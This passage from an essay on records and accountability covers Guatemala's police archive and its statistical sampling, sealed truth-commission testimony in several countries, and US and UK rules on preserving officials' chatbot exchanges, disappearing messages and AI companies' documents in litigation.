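Guatemala's truth commission worked largely without police and army files. Lovell, in *The Archive That Never Was*, describes how army and police personnel repeatedly kept the commission from seeing official records. According to the Asociación en Guatemala de Amigos de la UNESCO's *Archivo Historico y Sitio de Memoria* (2025), the state had denied for years that the police archive existed. In 1999 the commission reported that state forces and their paramilitary allies were responsible for 93 percent of the abuses it had documented in the armed conflict of 1960 to 1996, in which about 200,000 people were killed or disappeared.

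In July 2005, staff of the government's human rights ombudsman inspected a police base in Guatemala City because neighbours were worried about stored explosives. In a disused building, they found the papers of the abolished National Police, mouldy and infested with rats and bats. Laid end to end, the bundles would stretch about eight kilometres. AHPN's *Informe de Avances 7o. Aniversario*, the archive's progress report, puts them at some 80 million sheets, dating from 1881 to 1997. Before the government had worked out what was in the files, the ombudsman obtained a court order giving his office the right to preserve and use them.

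Reading the whole archive would have taken decades. In 2006 its managers asked statisticians from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) how they could learn what was in it sooner. HRDAG's *Guatemalan National Police Archive Project* describes the solution, a random sample drawn in several stages. Random selection also meant that critics could not accuse the team of picking only the most damning pages.

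The team had no inventory to sample from, and the labels on the bundles were sometimes wrong. *Speaking Stats to Justice*, an essay in Chance by Daniel Guzmán, one of the statisticians, describes how they sampled the documents. They listed every "container" of paper, such as a bookshelf, a set of drawers or a patch of floor, and chose some at random. They then chose random three-dimensional coordinates within these containers, and coders with masks and tape measures took the documents at those points. The team repeated this in waves of three to four weeks. In February 2007 a sinkhole swallowed a street block less than a mile away, and the archivists began packing everything into boxes they could move in an emergency. The containers no longer stayed in place for a whole wave, so the statisticians dropped the step of choosing containers after the ninth wave.

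Researchers can estimate totals for the whole archive by giving each sampled document a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. If the team chose one container in 20 and then gave each document inside it a 1 in 5,000 chance, every document drawn from that container would represent 100,000. Adding up the weights of all the sampled documents that mention a kidnapping would then estimate how many such documents exist. The chances of selection depend on the size of each stack, and Guzmán found that measurement errors of a few centimetres could change the results considerably.

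HRDAG's *Update on Work in Guatemala and the AHPN* (2019) estimates that 19.9 percent of the documents from 1960 to 1996, or about 7 million, record events such as captures, killings and disappearances. These events also include ordinary detentions and homicides, so 7 million is not a count of documents about political crimes. About 3 million documents contain information about perpetrators, and roughly nine in ten of these give at least one name or surname.

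The files soon reached the courts. Edgar Fernando García, a 26-year-old student and union leader, had disappeared in 1984 after police seized him on his way to work. Researchers at the archive found 667 documents relevant to his case, including a proposal to reward four officers for an operation against two "subversives" at the time and place of his capture. At the trial of two of the officers in October 2010, Guzmán compared the 667 documents with the random sample. They were much like the rest of the archive in age, format and physical condition, but the police leadership and units that coordinated operations had been informed of 70 percent of them, compared with about 30 percent of the documents in the sample.

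The similarity is useful evidence of authenticity, because papers planted later would probably stand out, though a careful forger could imitate the common features. The 70 percent figure is harder to interpret, because researchers had chosen those documents for their content, as Guzmán acknowledges, and papers about an important operation would be expected to go to senior people. The figure supports the claim that commanders knew of this operation, but gives little indication of how unusual that was. The judges convicted both men of forced disappearance, sentenced each to 40 years and ordered an investigation of their superiors. Later trials led to the conviction of the former police chief, and police files also helped prosecutors in cases over the burning of the Spanish embassy in 1980 and the abduction of a 14-year-old boy, Marco Antonio Molina Theissen.

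These successes made enemies for the archive. In August 2018 the government of President Jimmy Morales removed the archive's director, Gustavo Meoño, a former guerrilla leader who had run it from the start, and dozens of staff lost their jobs. The following May the interior minister, who oversaw the police, proposed taking the files back. The Intercept's *A Vast Archive Exposed the Secret History of Kidnapping and Assassination* (2019) reports that he wanted to restrict public access by invoking the national security exemption in Guatemala's freedom of information law. He was also considering legal action against the Swiss government and the University of Texas at Austin, which held copies.

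The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the archive was part of the nation's cultural heritage, and that the culture ministry should keep it and had to give it enough money and staff. *Invisible, Silenced, and All but Abandoned* (Doyle and Dorfman, 2025) describes what followed. The average annual budget fell from about $1 million in 2016–18 to $124,000 in 2019–22. The archive had 63 staff in 2017 and 17 in March 2025, of whom four were guards, one was a courier and one was a cleaner who sometimes helped with searches. Its databases had 5,794 users in 2017 and 574 in 2022. When Doyle and Dorfman visited, they found no street sign, telephone number or website, and only one employee who fully understood the search system. Soon afterwards the database failed, and the public still had no access at the end of August, even though nobody had sealed or burned any files.

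The copies abroad have therefore become much more important. Doyle and Dorfman put the Texas copy at 20 million records, while the University of Texas at Austin site lists over 10 million scanned images. By either count, it covers a minority of the 80 million sheets, because scanning started with selected groups of papers and slowed sharply after 2018. A Guatemalan interior minister cannot reach the Texas copy unless he wins in a foreign court. The archive's own reports on its holdings now survive online only in Texas.

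Other Guatemalan files were in a similar position in 2026. *Guatemala races to save 60,000 case files of testimony about abuses* (Pérez, 2026) reports that archivists are hurrying to secure testimonies collected by a reparations programme before President Bernardo Arévalo's term ends in January 2028. *Guatemala y la ONU buscan salvar del deterioro el archivo de víctimas* (EFE, 2026) puts the number at more than 57,000 and reports that physical decay also threatens them. The army's records are still mostly inaccessible. In July, UN experts asked the government to open military archives and installations to the search for the disappeared (Peña, 2026, *ONU insta a Guatemala a abrir archivos militares*).

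### Four archives of testimony

The police wrote their files for their own use, so no one had promised anything to the people named in them. After public discussion, the archive's managers opened the files without redaction, which was controversial among archivists. Witnesses, by contrast, usually testified on agreed terms.

In Chile, a commission chaired by Bishop Sergio Valech took testimony from more than 35,000 people about political imprisonment and torture under the Pinochet dictatorship. It reported in 2004, and that December, Law 19.992 sealed the testimonies and supporting documents for 50 years, even from judges. By the time the seal ends in 2054, almost everyone who could stand trial will be dead. Witnesses kept the right to release their own statements, and from 2015 a group of activists helped survivors request their files and, if they wished, publish them. In 2017 President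 Michelle Bachelet backed a bill to open the archive to the courts, but it had not passed when she left office in March 2018.

Ireland's commission on mother and baby homes, institutions that housed unmarried mothers and their children, reported in January 2021. About 550 people had spoken to its confidential committee, which recorded the interviews and then deleted the recordings. The committee maintained that witnesses knew the recordings were only an aid to writing the report, but several survivors said nobody had told them. Some also said the report misrepresented their testimony, and they could not prove this without the recordings. In February, shortly before the commission dissolved, the government recovered the recordings from backup tapes, much as investigators of the Iran–Contra affair had recovered Oliver North's emails.

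The rest of the Irish archive had already caused a dispute in October 2020, when the government planned to close it for 30 years. After a public outcry, the government accepted legal advice that European data protection law gave people the right to request their own personal data in the files. Survivors can use this right to obtain their own testimony, including the recovered audio. The right does not help historians, or a daughter looking for what the archive holds about her dead mother. Irish law also bars courts from using a witness's testimony to a commission of investigation as evidence against that witness.

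Canada went furthest in letting witnesses decide whether their records would be kept. About 38,000 former pupils of residential schools, where the state and churches had placed Indigenous children, claimed compensation for abuse through a confidential process that ran alongside the country's truth commission. The federal government argued that the files were government records subject to archival law, while the official in charge of the process wanted them destroyed. In *Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine* (2017), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order that gave claimants 15 years to choose to have their records preserved at the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation in Winnipeg. The remaining files would then be destroyed. The deadline is 19 September 2027, and the choice was still open in late 2026.

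The default matters a great deal because it also applies to claimants who died before choosing or never heard about the choice. The court recognised that some of them might have wanted their records kept, but it considered losing those records a lesser injustice than disclosing accounts that people had given in the belief that nobody else would ever read them. I can't think of a default that would avoid both harms, although sealing the unclaimed files for a century would at least have postponed the decision.

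South Africa's commission held many of its hearings in public, yet researchers have struggled to get access to its files. When it wound down its main work in 1999, 34 boxes of sensitive material went to the government instead of the National Archives, and for some time officials gave conflicting answers about where they were. The South African History Archive, an independent organisation, used access to information law and the courts to find out, and later obtained transcripts of closed hearings. Much of the remaining collection is in the National Archives, but the Justice Department has controlled access and dealt with requests case by case.

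### Whether to keep the promise

Supporters of sealing argue that witnesses would not testify without it. Many Chilean survivors had never told their families about the torture, and victims of sexual abuse often speak only if they can remain anonymous. An insider who describes how a secret unit worked may be in physical danger. Breaking a promise of confidentiality also discourages witnesses at later inquiries, who will know what happened to earlier ones.

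It is hard to tell how much of the testimony depends on secrecy. Chilean witnesses could qualify for a pension and Canadian claimants for compensation, so they had another reason to come forward. OHCHR warns that commissions which pay reparations themselves may distort who comes forward and what they say. South Africa's commission was known for its public hearings and still collected about 21,000 statements from victims, which suggests that many victims will speak openly. This is weaker evidence about insiders, because the commission attracted them with amnesty for full confessions of politically motivated crimes, a stronger incentive than confidentiality.

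The case for opening the files is strongest when the seal protects someone other than the witness. A Chilean survivor who names a torturer may want a judge to read the statement, but under a blanket seal the judge has to find that survivor independently and ask for the account again, and the survivor may die first. Historians also cannot check whether the report reflects the testimony, which was the complaint in Ireland. A long seal also gives the custodian decades to lose or neglect files that no outsider can inspect.

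But opening files does not guarantee prosecutions. South Africa's commission passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, and very few led to trials over the next two decades. In 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up a judicial inquiry under Sisi Khampepe, a retired Constitutional Court judge, into whether political interference had kept cases from going to trial.

Most of the compromises divide the archive, so that different people can read different parts of it at different times:

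- Consent lets each witness decide, ideally when giving the statement. It works poorly for people who have died, and for a statement that also contains somebody else's secrets.
- Redaction removes names so that others can read the remainder. Canada combined it with consent, to protect third parties in the files that claimants chose to preserve. It is slow, and in a small village the story alone may identify the witness.
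- Staged opening admits the witness at once, a judge on request and the public after a fixed period. The Chilean bill would have added the middle stage.

Asking witnesses for consent at the start looks like the best of these options, because it takes almost no effort and nobody has to guess decades later what they wanted. A witness can let courts but not journalists read a statement, or let anyone read it after the witness's death. Neither Chile nor Ireland did this properly, and both later argued about what witnesses had understood. The same question will come up for any deposit of sealed AI records.

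### What these files can establish

Truth commissions are good at describing patterns but much weaker on individual cases. Thousands of independent statements about the same barracks are strong evidence that soldiers tortured people there, even if some of the statements are mistaken. But a commission's finding that names a perpetrator is not a verdict. OHCHR says commissions produce a "global truth", which often disappoints victims who hoped a commission would solve their own case.

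The statements are also not a random sample, because they come from people who survived, heard about the commission, trusted it and could get to a statement-taker. One province may have twice as many reported killings as another because it had twice as many field offices. Women's experiences, and sexual violence in particular, tend to be underreported.

Captured archives have different gaps. Guzmán could sample the Guatemalan police files at random and so describe what the archive contained, but not what the police had left out. The overwhelming majority of the documents had circulated in towns, whereas many of the worst massacres took place in the countryside, where the army was the main force. A researcher who relied on the police archive alone would be badly wrong about where the war's violence took place. Officers also invented some of the personal information in the files. Guberek (2017)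 argues in *Calling death by its name* that Guatemala's violent institutions also obscured their own records, and that the way they recorded deaths helped make repression possible. An authentic and complete file can still conceal a student's murder by listing the victim as an unidentified body.

The truth commission's testimony and the police archive corrected each other to some extent. Witnesses described abductions that the police had denied, and 20 years later an internal commendation named the officers. An inquiry into an AI company's decisions might have neither kind of evidence. In the invented case, the model's release could harm millions of people, who could testify to the harm but not to the vote. Only the directors and a few others were in the room, and most of them would have lawyers. The company's files are unlikely to turn up by chance in a disused building, so the inquiry would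 mostly have to ask the company for them, along with the AI agent's logs. Investigators can ask a human witness follow-up questions and promise confidentiality in return for testimony, but they can't do either with a log.

This makes the few human witnesses more valuable and strengthens the case for offering them secrecy. The engineer who emailed the memo to the directors might confirm this in private but not in public, fearing they would never work in the industry again. If the inquiry's founding law did not protect that statement, the company's lawyers could try to obtain it in the first lawsuit.

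An inquiry that received ten million files could also use the Guatemalan sampling method, drawing a random sample to find out what the files contained without relying on the company's labels. If the company claimed that someone had fabricated the memo, investigators could compare it with a sample of ordinary memos from the same system, as Guzmán did with the García documents. But Guzmán could sample from the whole archive because he could walk around the warehouse and list every shelf. Investigators who sample files the company has already selected will learn only about that selection, so they would need access to the whole system or an independent index of what it held.

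## Government records now: chatbot prompts, disappearing messages and presidential papers

In the invented case, the company notifies a government agency of the release, and the official who opens the notice may well ask a chatbot what to do. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, cites an official's figure of more than 3.4 million AI users across the US government in May. That August, the National Archives told agencies which exchanges with AI they have to keep. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was arguing in court that Congress could not make the president keep any records.

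Memos, statutes and judgments establish what officials have to do. If the public finds out whether officials do it, it is usually through leaks, lawsuits and inquiries.

### When a chatbot exchange is a federal record

The Federal Records Act covers federal agencies, but not the president or his closest staff. Information is a federal record under the Act if an agency made or received it in connection with public business and it is "preserved or appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of what the government did or because the information itself is valuable.

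The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on 21 August 2026, depends mostly on the second condition. Using an AI tool does not create a record by itself. Agencies have to consider what happened to the material afterwards, including whether anyone used it for official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it or put it into an agency system. They also have to consider whether they controlled it and whether they need it for legal or business reasons. For common kinds of material, the results are roughly as follows.

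| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system, and either circulated or used for more than personal convenience | Kept only for the employee's own convenience |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Results that nobody acted on |
| AI meeting summaries | Sent to colleagues, or serving as the official record of the meeting | Notes to refresh the user's own memory |
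| Audit trails (logs of prompts and results) | Captured by the agency and used, for example in an investigation | Left in the AI system, or kept as a memory aid |
| Software | Written by or for the agency, or significantly modified | Off-the-shelf products such as ChatGPT |

The rule for meeting summaries is sensible because an AI summary that colleagues have received is evidence of what they were told, even if it misstates what happened at the meeting.

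An agency has not necessarily "received" material stored on a vendor's service, such as ChatGPT or Claude, unless somebody captures it in an agency system, for example by downloading it, and uses it officially. A company could therefore hold a complete log of an official's work without that log being a government record, and the company's deletion settings would determine how long the log was kept.

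The exception for personal convenience extends an older rule about rough notes and private calendars. In the National Archives' example, an employee explores topics for a white paper with a chatbot and leaves logging on in case she wants to look back. She then changes the paper's focus and never uses or shares the results, so few people would want to keep the log.

Agencies can also destroy many AI records early. An agency may destroy a transitory record, which it needs for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial obligations, as soon as the record is no longer useful. It may destroy an intermediary record, which is used to create a later record, once the later record exists. A final report follows the schedule for reports, whether a person or an AI drafted it. The general schedules do not yet cover data managed solely for training AI or policy documents about AI, so an agency needs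 specific approval before it can destroy those.

The guidance applies only to the Federal Records Act. According to the covering note, the National Archives' *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026), the guidance sets no policy on e-discovery, the handing over of electronic evidence in lawsuits. A litigation hold could therefore require an agency to keep a log that the guidance would otherwise allow it to delete.

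### An official who adopts a chatbot's suggestion

Suppose the official describes the company's disputed safety test to a commercial chatbot and asks for options. The chatbot suggests accepting the notice, asking for a second test, or limiting the model to selected customers. The official chooses to accept the notice, writes a one-page decision memo and closes the browser tab without saving the exchange.

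The official relied on the exchange to make a decision, which suggests it is a record. But the National Archives lists prompts and outputs as likely records only when someone has saved them in an agency system, and this exchange exists only on the vendor's servers. A lawyer could defend either answer. The agency has "principal responsibility" for deciding whether the exchange is a record, and the people whose decision is in question may work there. Even if the agency called the exchange a record, it could treat it as an intermediary one and allow its deletion once the decision memo was finished.

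The duty to document the decision itself is firmer. Agencies must record how they formed and carried out their basic policies and decisions, and must allow proper scrutiny by Congress. The one-page memo might satisfy that duty without mentioning the chatbot. An investigator would then learn that the official accepted the notice, but not who or what suggested it, or what other options the chatbot gave. Most importantly, the investigator could not see how the official had described the test to the chatbot. If the prompt left out the researcher's objection, the advice was unsound, and the memo might not show this.

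If the official had pasted the same three options into an email to a superior, the email would have been a record covered by the agency's schedule for email. It is hard to see why pasting them into an email should make so much difference to what an inquiry can learn.

### Objections to the guidance, and the case for it

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies which create no records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues more broadly that because a chatbot's answer depends on the prompt, the data behind the model and its programming, the public should be able to learn all of these, just as it can learn which people helped to shape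 a policy. Marcum (2026), in a post about the guidance, complained that there seemed to have been no opportunity to comment on it.

One practical argument for the guidance is that millions of employees ask chatbots to fix sentences and explain acronyms, and keeping every request would make the important exchanges harder to find. Officials have also always been free to throw away rough notes. Many would stop asking chatbots half-formed questions, or would ask them on a personal phone, if they expected strangers to read them later.

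These are good reasons not to keep everything, but they apply to the employee with the abandoned white paper, not to the official with the company's notice. A chatbot that proposes options is more like an adviser than a notebook, and if a human adviser had emailed the same options, the agency would have had to keep the email.

The main flaw in the guidance is that it gives so much weight to where an exchange is stored, which officials can choose for themselves. An agency could easily fix this by requiring staff to save any exchange they rely on in a decision, and it would lose very little by letting them delete the rest. The National Archives recommends that agencies adopt formal AI policies, and the guidance doesn't prevent them from including such a rule.

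Some states put more emphasis on what an exchange was for. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* says AI interactions are public records if the input or output meets the state's definition of a record. Staff decide how long to keep an interaction based on its subject and purpose. In North Carolina, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*, records of prompts are subject to retention requirements, and officials generally may not destroy a public record unless a retention schedule allows it. The official's exchange would be more likely to survive under either approach.

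California has not settled whether its public records law covers chatbot prompts and outputs. Choi (2026) describes a request to a California city for its "generative AI records" and expects such requests to test the question. The duty to keep a prompt is separate from the duty to disclose it. North Carolina's retention rules, for example, apply even to records that confidentiality laws prevent the public from reading.

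### Presidential papers after Watergate

Chats in the White House come under a different law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978. For nearly two centuries, presidents owned their papers and took them home when they left office, and Congress had to buy George Washington's. This ended with Watergate, the scandal over a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters and President Richard Nixon's attempts to cover up his staff's involvement. After Nixon resigned in 1974, an agreement would have let him order his records destroyed, including secret tapes of his conversations. Congress passed a law ordering him to hand them over, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1977. The 1978 act made the official records of all future presidents public property.

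The Act leaves a serving president in control of the records but requires him to document his official decisions. He may destroy a record only if it no longer has any value and he has obtained the Archivist of the United States's written views. If the Archivist alerts Congress, the president must wait 60 days before destroying the record. The public can generally request the records five years after he leaves office, though categories such as defence secrets and confidential advice can be withheld for up to twelve years. Since 2014, staff who use a private messaging account for official business have had to copy or forward the message to an official account within 20 days.

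The definition of a presidential record is broader than that of a federal record in one respect, because it covers material that the president and his advisers create or receive in carrying out their duties, whether or not anyone preserved it or should have. If a White House aide asked a chatbot for options, the exchange would therefore be more clearly a record than the agency official's, although a lawyer might still dispute whether the aide had "received" an answer that stayed on the vendor's server.

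On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the whole Act unconstitutional and concluded that the president need no longer comply with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* explains that the executive branch customarily treats the office's opinions as binding.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) starts from the principle that Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists and those they imply. The opinion says Congress may demand information that helps it to legislate, but may not preserve the president's papers merely for posterity. It argues that Congress may regulate agencies because it created them, but that the Constitution created the presidency. It compares the Act to a law taking the papers of Supreme Court justices, which it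 considers plainly forbidden. The Supreme Court's 1977 ruling in Nixon's case is an obstacle to this argument, and the opinion treats it as a response to an emergency or, failing that, as a mistake.

Much of the history in the opinion concerns requests from Congress to see a president's papers. In 1792 Washington's Cabinet agreed that he could withhold documents from a congressional committee if releasing them would harm the public, and many later presidents refused similar requests. This history only weakly supports the opinion's conclusion, because the Act gives Congress no general right to read a serving president's files and is mainly about preserving them. The tradition of private ownership is more relevant, but it had a drawback, as the opinion acknowledges. President Taft observed that some of the most interesting documents of an administration were lost to the public record.

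### The injunction and the appeal

The day after the opinion, White House counsel David Warrington told staff to keep preserving their records. He told them to use official email and not to permanently delete emails or files from the White House network. They had to keep text messages only if the messages were the sole record of a decision or government action, or contained unique information. He encouraged them to copy such information into an email or memorandum.

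Historians and watchdog groups sued, and Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted a preliminary injunction on 20 May. His opinion, *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), identifies three gaps between the new guidance and the Act. The rule on text messages would preserve almost none of them, because a message no longer counts as unique once someone has summarised it in an email. The government showed that it archived texts from work phones but gave no such assurance about personal phones, which the guidance told staff to avoid "whenever possible".

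The guidance also did not cover records that the president or vice president created. The government conceded that White House systems would not automatically save anything the president wrote on a personal device. Its lawyer could not promise that the president would notify the Archivist before destroying a record.

On the constitutional question, Bates relied on two powers of Congress that, he noted, the Justice Department's opinion had not mentioned. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for "Territory or other Property belonging to the United States", and courts have applied this to electricity and wild animals as well as land. Congress may also pass laws to organise how the government works and keep officials honest. Bates accepted that presidents had once owned their papers, but reasoned that Congress could claim future presidents' papers before those presidents acquired any right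 to them.

The government also argued that the Act burdened the president's staff and discouraged advisers from speaking candidly. Bates found no evidence of the burden. Presidents had complied for almost 50 years, including Trump in his first term, and the Office of Legal Counsel itself had told Congress in 1978 that the bill raised no substantial separation-of-powers problem. As for candour, the records stay closed for years after a president leaves office, and the former president can go to court to keep privileged material secret.

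The judge found that the Act was likely constitutional and that there was a substantial risk of losing records, but he did not find that anyone had destroyed any.

Bates's order took effect on 26 May. According to CBS News, it binds the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, her deputy Stephen Miller, the National Security Council and the other staff of the president's executive office. It does not bind Trump or Vice President JD Vance, since courts generally avoid telling a president how to perform his duties. Bates also refused to make staff report it if the president destroys records. An aide who receives a note from Trump must keep it, but the order would not stop Trump from tearing up a note he had shown to nobody.

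Even if the Act survives, judges can enforce only part of it. Scott Armstrong's lawsuits over the Iran–Contra emails established that courts may review the rules for what counts as a presidential record, but not how a president manages the records he acknowledges as presidential. Bates could intervene because the administration had rejected the Act altogether and so could not claim to be acting under it. An administration that accepted the Act but quietly neglected it would be much harder to sue.

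White House spokeswoman Abigail Jackson told The Daily Signal that Trump would "maintain a rigorous records retention program" (*Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion*). He may do so, but a voluntary programme can end whenever the president chooses, and outsiders will not be able to inspect most of the records until years after he leaves office.

The government appealed. American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026) describes briefs that lawmakers, former national archivists and national security veterans filed in support of the plaintiffs. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that at the hearing on 16 October, the judges pressed the administration's lawyer on where the president's authority over his work documents ended. Hostile questions only roughly indicate how judges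 will rule, and the court does not appear to have decided the case by early December. NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) suggests that the case could reach the Supreme Court.

### The president's conversations with Grok

The dispute soon became relevant to AI. In October 2026 TIME reported that Trump had talked to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, during an Oval Office meeting with Musk the previous December. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many would celebrate. Weeks later, Trump ordered the operation that captured Maduro.

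On 28 October, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump to ask whether the reports were true. They told him that any prompts he or his staff had used in their official duties, and the answers, belonged to the United States and had to be preserved (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). The letter names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok. They also asked for a briefing by 11 November on the president's use of AI, the handling of the records and the safeguards for classified information, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

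The Korea Times points out that no evidence shows Grok's answer determined the operation. The answer may have confirmed a decision Trump had already made, or he may have asked out of curiosity. The officials' account, which covers only one question and one answer, cannot distinguish these possibilities. A full log could help by showing what he asked first, how he worded it and whether he asked about the risks.

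Citing CNN, the letter also describes how the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report, then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Officials found the error in time, but to learn why the author believed the chatbot, investigators would need a log of the exchange as well as the finished report.

An administration official replied that the White House keeps all required records in accordance with the law, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports. That reply gives little assurance, because the administration is also arguing that the law is void. If the conversation took place on Musk's phone or account, his company may hold the only full copy, and it has no obvious duty to keep it for historians. Raskin and Garcia could not compel an answer when they wrote, but their party won the House a week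 later and will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027.

### Signal messages and the problem of compliance

Chatbots tend to save conversations by default, but Signal and WhatsApp let users set messages to delete themselves. Officials often use these apps on their own phones. The rules are fairly clear. The 20-day rule for private accounts applies to agency staff as well as White House staff. In Washington, D.C., the city's open-government office advises in training slides that "the platform may not matter" if people are discussing government business, and it lists Signal and WhatsApp as possible sources of public records (Open DC, 2026).

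Clear rules have not prevented the loss of records. In March 2025 senior US officials discussed imminent strikes on Yemen in a Signal group that mistakenly included a journalist, and some of the messages were set to disappear. The group included Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting Archivist of the United States. The CIA later told a court that its director's phone held the chat's name and settings but none of its substantive messages.

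E Pluribus Unum's *U.S. National Archives reminds all officials* (2025) contrasts the National Archives' general reminder to new appointees with a clearer White House policy for the staff of DOGE, the office Trump set up to cut government spending. The policy required staff to preserve all work-related communications in any format, which meant turning off automatic deletion. Plaintiffs in one lawsuit still accuse DOGE of repeatedly failing to preserve records and of using apps such as Signal, an allegation that the policy's existence does not disprove.

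Compliance is difficult to check because the person who sent a message is usually responsible for preserving it. If an official never forwards a Signal chat, the agency's own files don't show that anything is missing, and the National Archives relies heavily on agencies' annual self-assessments. The Yemen chat became public only because a journalist was in it, so it doesn't show how common such losses are, and neither do the known purges of state files.

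Secrecy can prevent outsiders from confirming that officials followed the rules. The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models. In the invented case, the company's notice and the officials' assessment of it would be federal records, and the agency would need an approved schedule before destroying them. But that duty does not entitle outsiders to read the files, and freedom of information law has exemptions for trade secrets and national security. The refusal is therefore not evidence that records are missing, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether officials assessed a model before its release or wrote their reasons afterwards.

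### Britain's rules on prompts and WhatsApp

The UK's Freedom of Information Act covers information that someone else holds on a public authority's behalf, so it can cover a chatbot exchange stored on a vendor's server. In 2025 New Scientist used the Act to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and the answers. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The case shows that a government can find and release such exchanges without much trouble, though a department could often withhold sensitive ones under the Act's exemptions.

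Britain has been more permissive about messaging apps. In 2022 the High Court rejected a challenge to ministers' use of self-deleting messages and private accounts. Guidance from 2023 allows officials to use WhatsApp for some government business but makes them responsible for copying significant information into official systems. Destroying a record to prevent its disclosure is a crime only if someone has already requested the record.

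The Covid-19 public inquiry had stronger powers. The Cabinet Office refused to hand over former prime minister Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages without first removing material it considered irrelevant. In July 2023 the High Court ruled that the inquiry was entitled to decide for itself what was relevant. But about 5,000 messages from the first half of 2020 were missing from Johnson's phone, and he told the inquiry he did not know exactly why.

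In Scotland, the former first minister Nicola Sturgeon told the inquiry she had deleted her messages. Scottish policy at the time was to copy the important points into the official record and then delete the conversation at least once a month, which is close to what the White House proposed for text messages in 2026. Sturgeon said everything relevant was on the official record. The inquiry could check this against some of her exchanges only because her chief of staff, Liz Lloyd, had kept copies, including messages about restrictions on pubs and restaurants.

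## AI companies' records: what lawsuits revealed and what laws require

In the invented case, the company made all eight documents, and the government has a copy of only one, the notice of the release. No archivist has to approve the company's deletions, and the public cannot use freedom of information law to request its files. Real AI developers are in a similar position. They train and test models on computers they own or rent, discuss the results on internal chat systems, and can treat most of this material as trade secrets. Suppliers and customers have some evidence of this work, but outsiders have learned most of what they know about the companies' decisions from leaks, former employees and lawsuits. Lawsuits are especially useful because a judge can order a company to hand over internal documents, and witnesses have to explain them under oath.

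### How a lawsuit reaches a company's files

In US civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas explains the rules in its *Order* (2026), from a suit that two of Elon Musk's companies brought against Apple and OpenAI. A party can obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless the material is privileged, usually because it is a confidential exchange with a lawyer about legal advice. A party that objects to a request must show why the request is improper.

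In a lawsuit, each side generally chooses which of its employees' files to search, picking the people most likely to have relevant documents. An opponent who wants to add a senior executive must show that this person probably has evidence nobody else has. In May 2026 the magistrate judge, Hal Ray, added Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, but refused to add its chief executive, Tim Cook. An investigator may find this test hard to meet, because the best proof that an executive has unique evidence is often in the files the investigator wants to search.

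Ray also held that a company controls any account its executives use for company business. The Musk companies in the case therefore had to produce relevant emails from his accounts at Tesla and SpaceX, which were not parties. By the same reasoning, the executives in the invented case could not withhold their chat thread from a court just because it was on their personal phones.

Discovery can only produce records that still exist. A company must preserve evidence once it knows about a lawsuit or should expect one. Its lawyers then normally issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting material that the case may need. Losing or destroying evidence in breach of this duty is called spoliation. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge act when electronic evidence is lost because a company didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and it can't be replaced from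 elsewhere. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair that harm. The judge may tell jurors to assume that the lost material was unfavourable to the company, or decide the whole case against it, only if there is proof that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

Whether a company is penalised for deleting records can depend heavily on the judge. For years, Google automatically deleted many internal chats after 24 hours unless employees chose to keep them, and it left that choice to them even during litigation. In 2023 the judge in Epic Games' lawsuit over Google's app store told jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt the company, and Google lost. The following year, the judge in the Justice Department's case over internet search criticised the same practice but imposed no penalty.

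The duty to preserve also begins too late for many records. If a chat tool deletes messages after a week, and nobody expects a lawsuit during that week, the deletion is lawful.

### Musk v. Altman and the founder's journal

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business without his knowledge. The case made public many of the founders' emails and text messages, along with parts of Brockman's private journal. OpenAI had already published some emails in its defence.

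The emails show that in 2017 the founders discussed creating a for-profit company, because they doubted a non-profit could raise enough money for computing. The talks failed over who would control the company. In September, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that the proposed terms could give him sole control of artificial general intelligence. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with the non-profit, and Altman said he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

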